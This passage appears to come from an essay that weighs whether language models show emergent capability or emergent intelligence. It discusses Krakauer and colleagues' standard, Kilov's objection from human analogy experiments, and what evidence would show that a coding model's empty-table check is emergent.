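Krakauer and colleagues don't think emergent capabilities are enough to give a model emergent intelligence, which they define as using a few general ideas to solve many different problems efficiently, often by analogy. Their example is the inverse square law, in which an effect weakens with the square of the distance. Physicists have applied it to gravity, electric charge and sound. A calculator has many efficient methods but can't adapt any of them to a new purpose. They call the physicists' reuse of one law doing "more with less", and think language models may only do "more with more".

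Kilov (2026) objects in *Emergence is Overrated* that most human thinking would fail this standard. In a well-known experiment, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read a story about a general who splits up an army so that small groups can converge on a fortress. In one version, only 3 of 15 found the matching solution without a hint. In another, every participant found it when told to use the story.

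People who could apply the idea mostly failed to see that it was relevant, much as a programmer who could fix a software defect may fail to notice it. Experts can be inflexible too. Kilov cites studies in which expert bridge players adapted less well than novices to arbitrary rule changes, and experienced accountants had more trouble than beginners with a tax law that replaced an old one. Kilov concludes that much expertise is a large stock of specialised responses, and that an AI system with millions of them could count as generally intelligent.

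Kilov is right that people often rely on familiar patterns, so a model's reliance on them doesn't prove that it lacks intelligence. But people and models may differ in how badly they do when the patterns stop working. On the altered logic puzzles, people did significantly better than the leading models of 2025. Kilov also accepts that scientists sometimes make the kind of leap that Krakauer and colleagues admire. The objection is strongest against their use of the word "intelligence" and has little bearing on their standard for emergent capability.

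The proof that Alpöge found with Claude is a harder test for the claim that language models show at best emergent capability. It adapted a method from a simpler setting, which is the sort of analogy Krakauer and colleagues have in mind, but Alpöge chose the method. The proof is strong evidence of capability, but less clear evidence that the model finds such analogies itself. Krakauer and colleagues also require low effort and low energy use, which a theorem can't demonstrate.

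Krakauer and colleagues also point out that people can learn from a sentence. In one experiment, humans and monkeys both learned groups of associations by trial and error, and their brains formed a similar structure. Verbal instructions let the humans form it within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has shown anything comparable in a language model. Models often change their answers after one sentence of instruction, for example when told that an empty table should produce an empty list. But to demonstrate something comparable, researchers would have to show that the sentence produced a new internal structure and that the model then used it.

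### Calling the check emergent

To find out whether the check is emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, researchers would have to test small and large models of the same family on many requests like the one for the bill function. Ideally they would train several models of each size, since one might fail by bad luck. They should measure the probability of a correct check as well as the pass rate. One function from one model can't show whether smaller models would have left the check out.

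The check for empty tables is a poor example of an ability nobody trained for. Even if no developer listed it as a goal, both pretraining and post-training can reward a model for writing such checks. Avoiding two payments of 12 marks in the invented market would be a better example, because no training text could have contained that market's rules.

A user's surprise is not evidence of emergence in any of the other senses. Someone who has never programmed may be astonished that the function rejects an empty table, while a programmer who has often written the same check hardly notices it, even though the model and its output are the same. Emergent behavior can also be unsurprising, as the flow of water is. At most, surprise is a reason to investigate, starting with how often the check appears in published code.

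The check would be emergent in the complexity scientists' sense if it came from a compact mechanism that researchers could also use to predict what the model does in other programs. They would have to find that mechanism and show that changing it changes the code, which nobody has done for the bill function.

Even a well-supported claim of emergence may not explain how the model handled the case. Two families of models might both start adding the check at 10 billion parameters, one because it is a usual precaution and the other because its larger models work out what happens when nobody is at the table. The check would be emergent in both families by Wei and colleagues' definition, but only the second family is likely to handle cases where the usual precaution is wrong.
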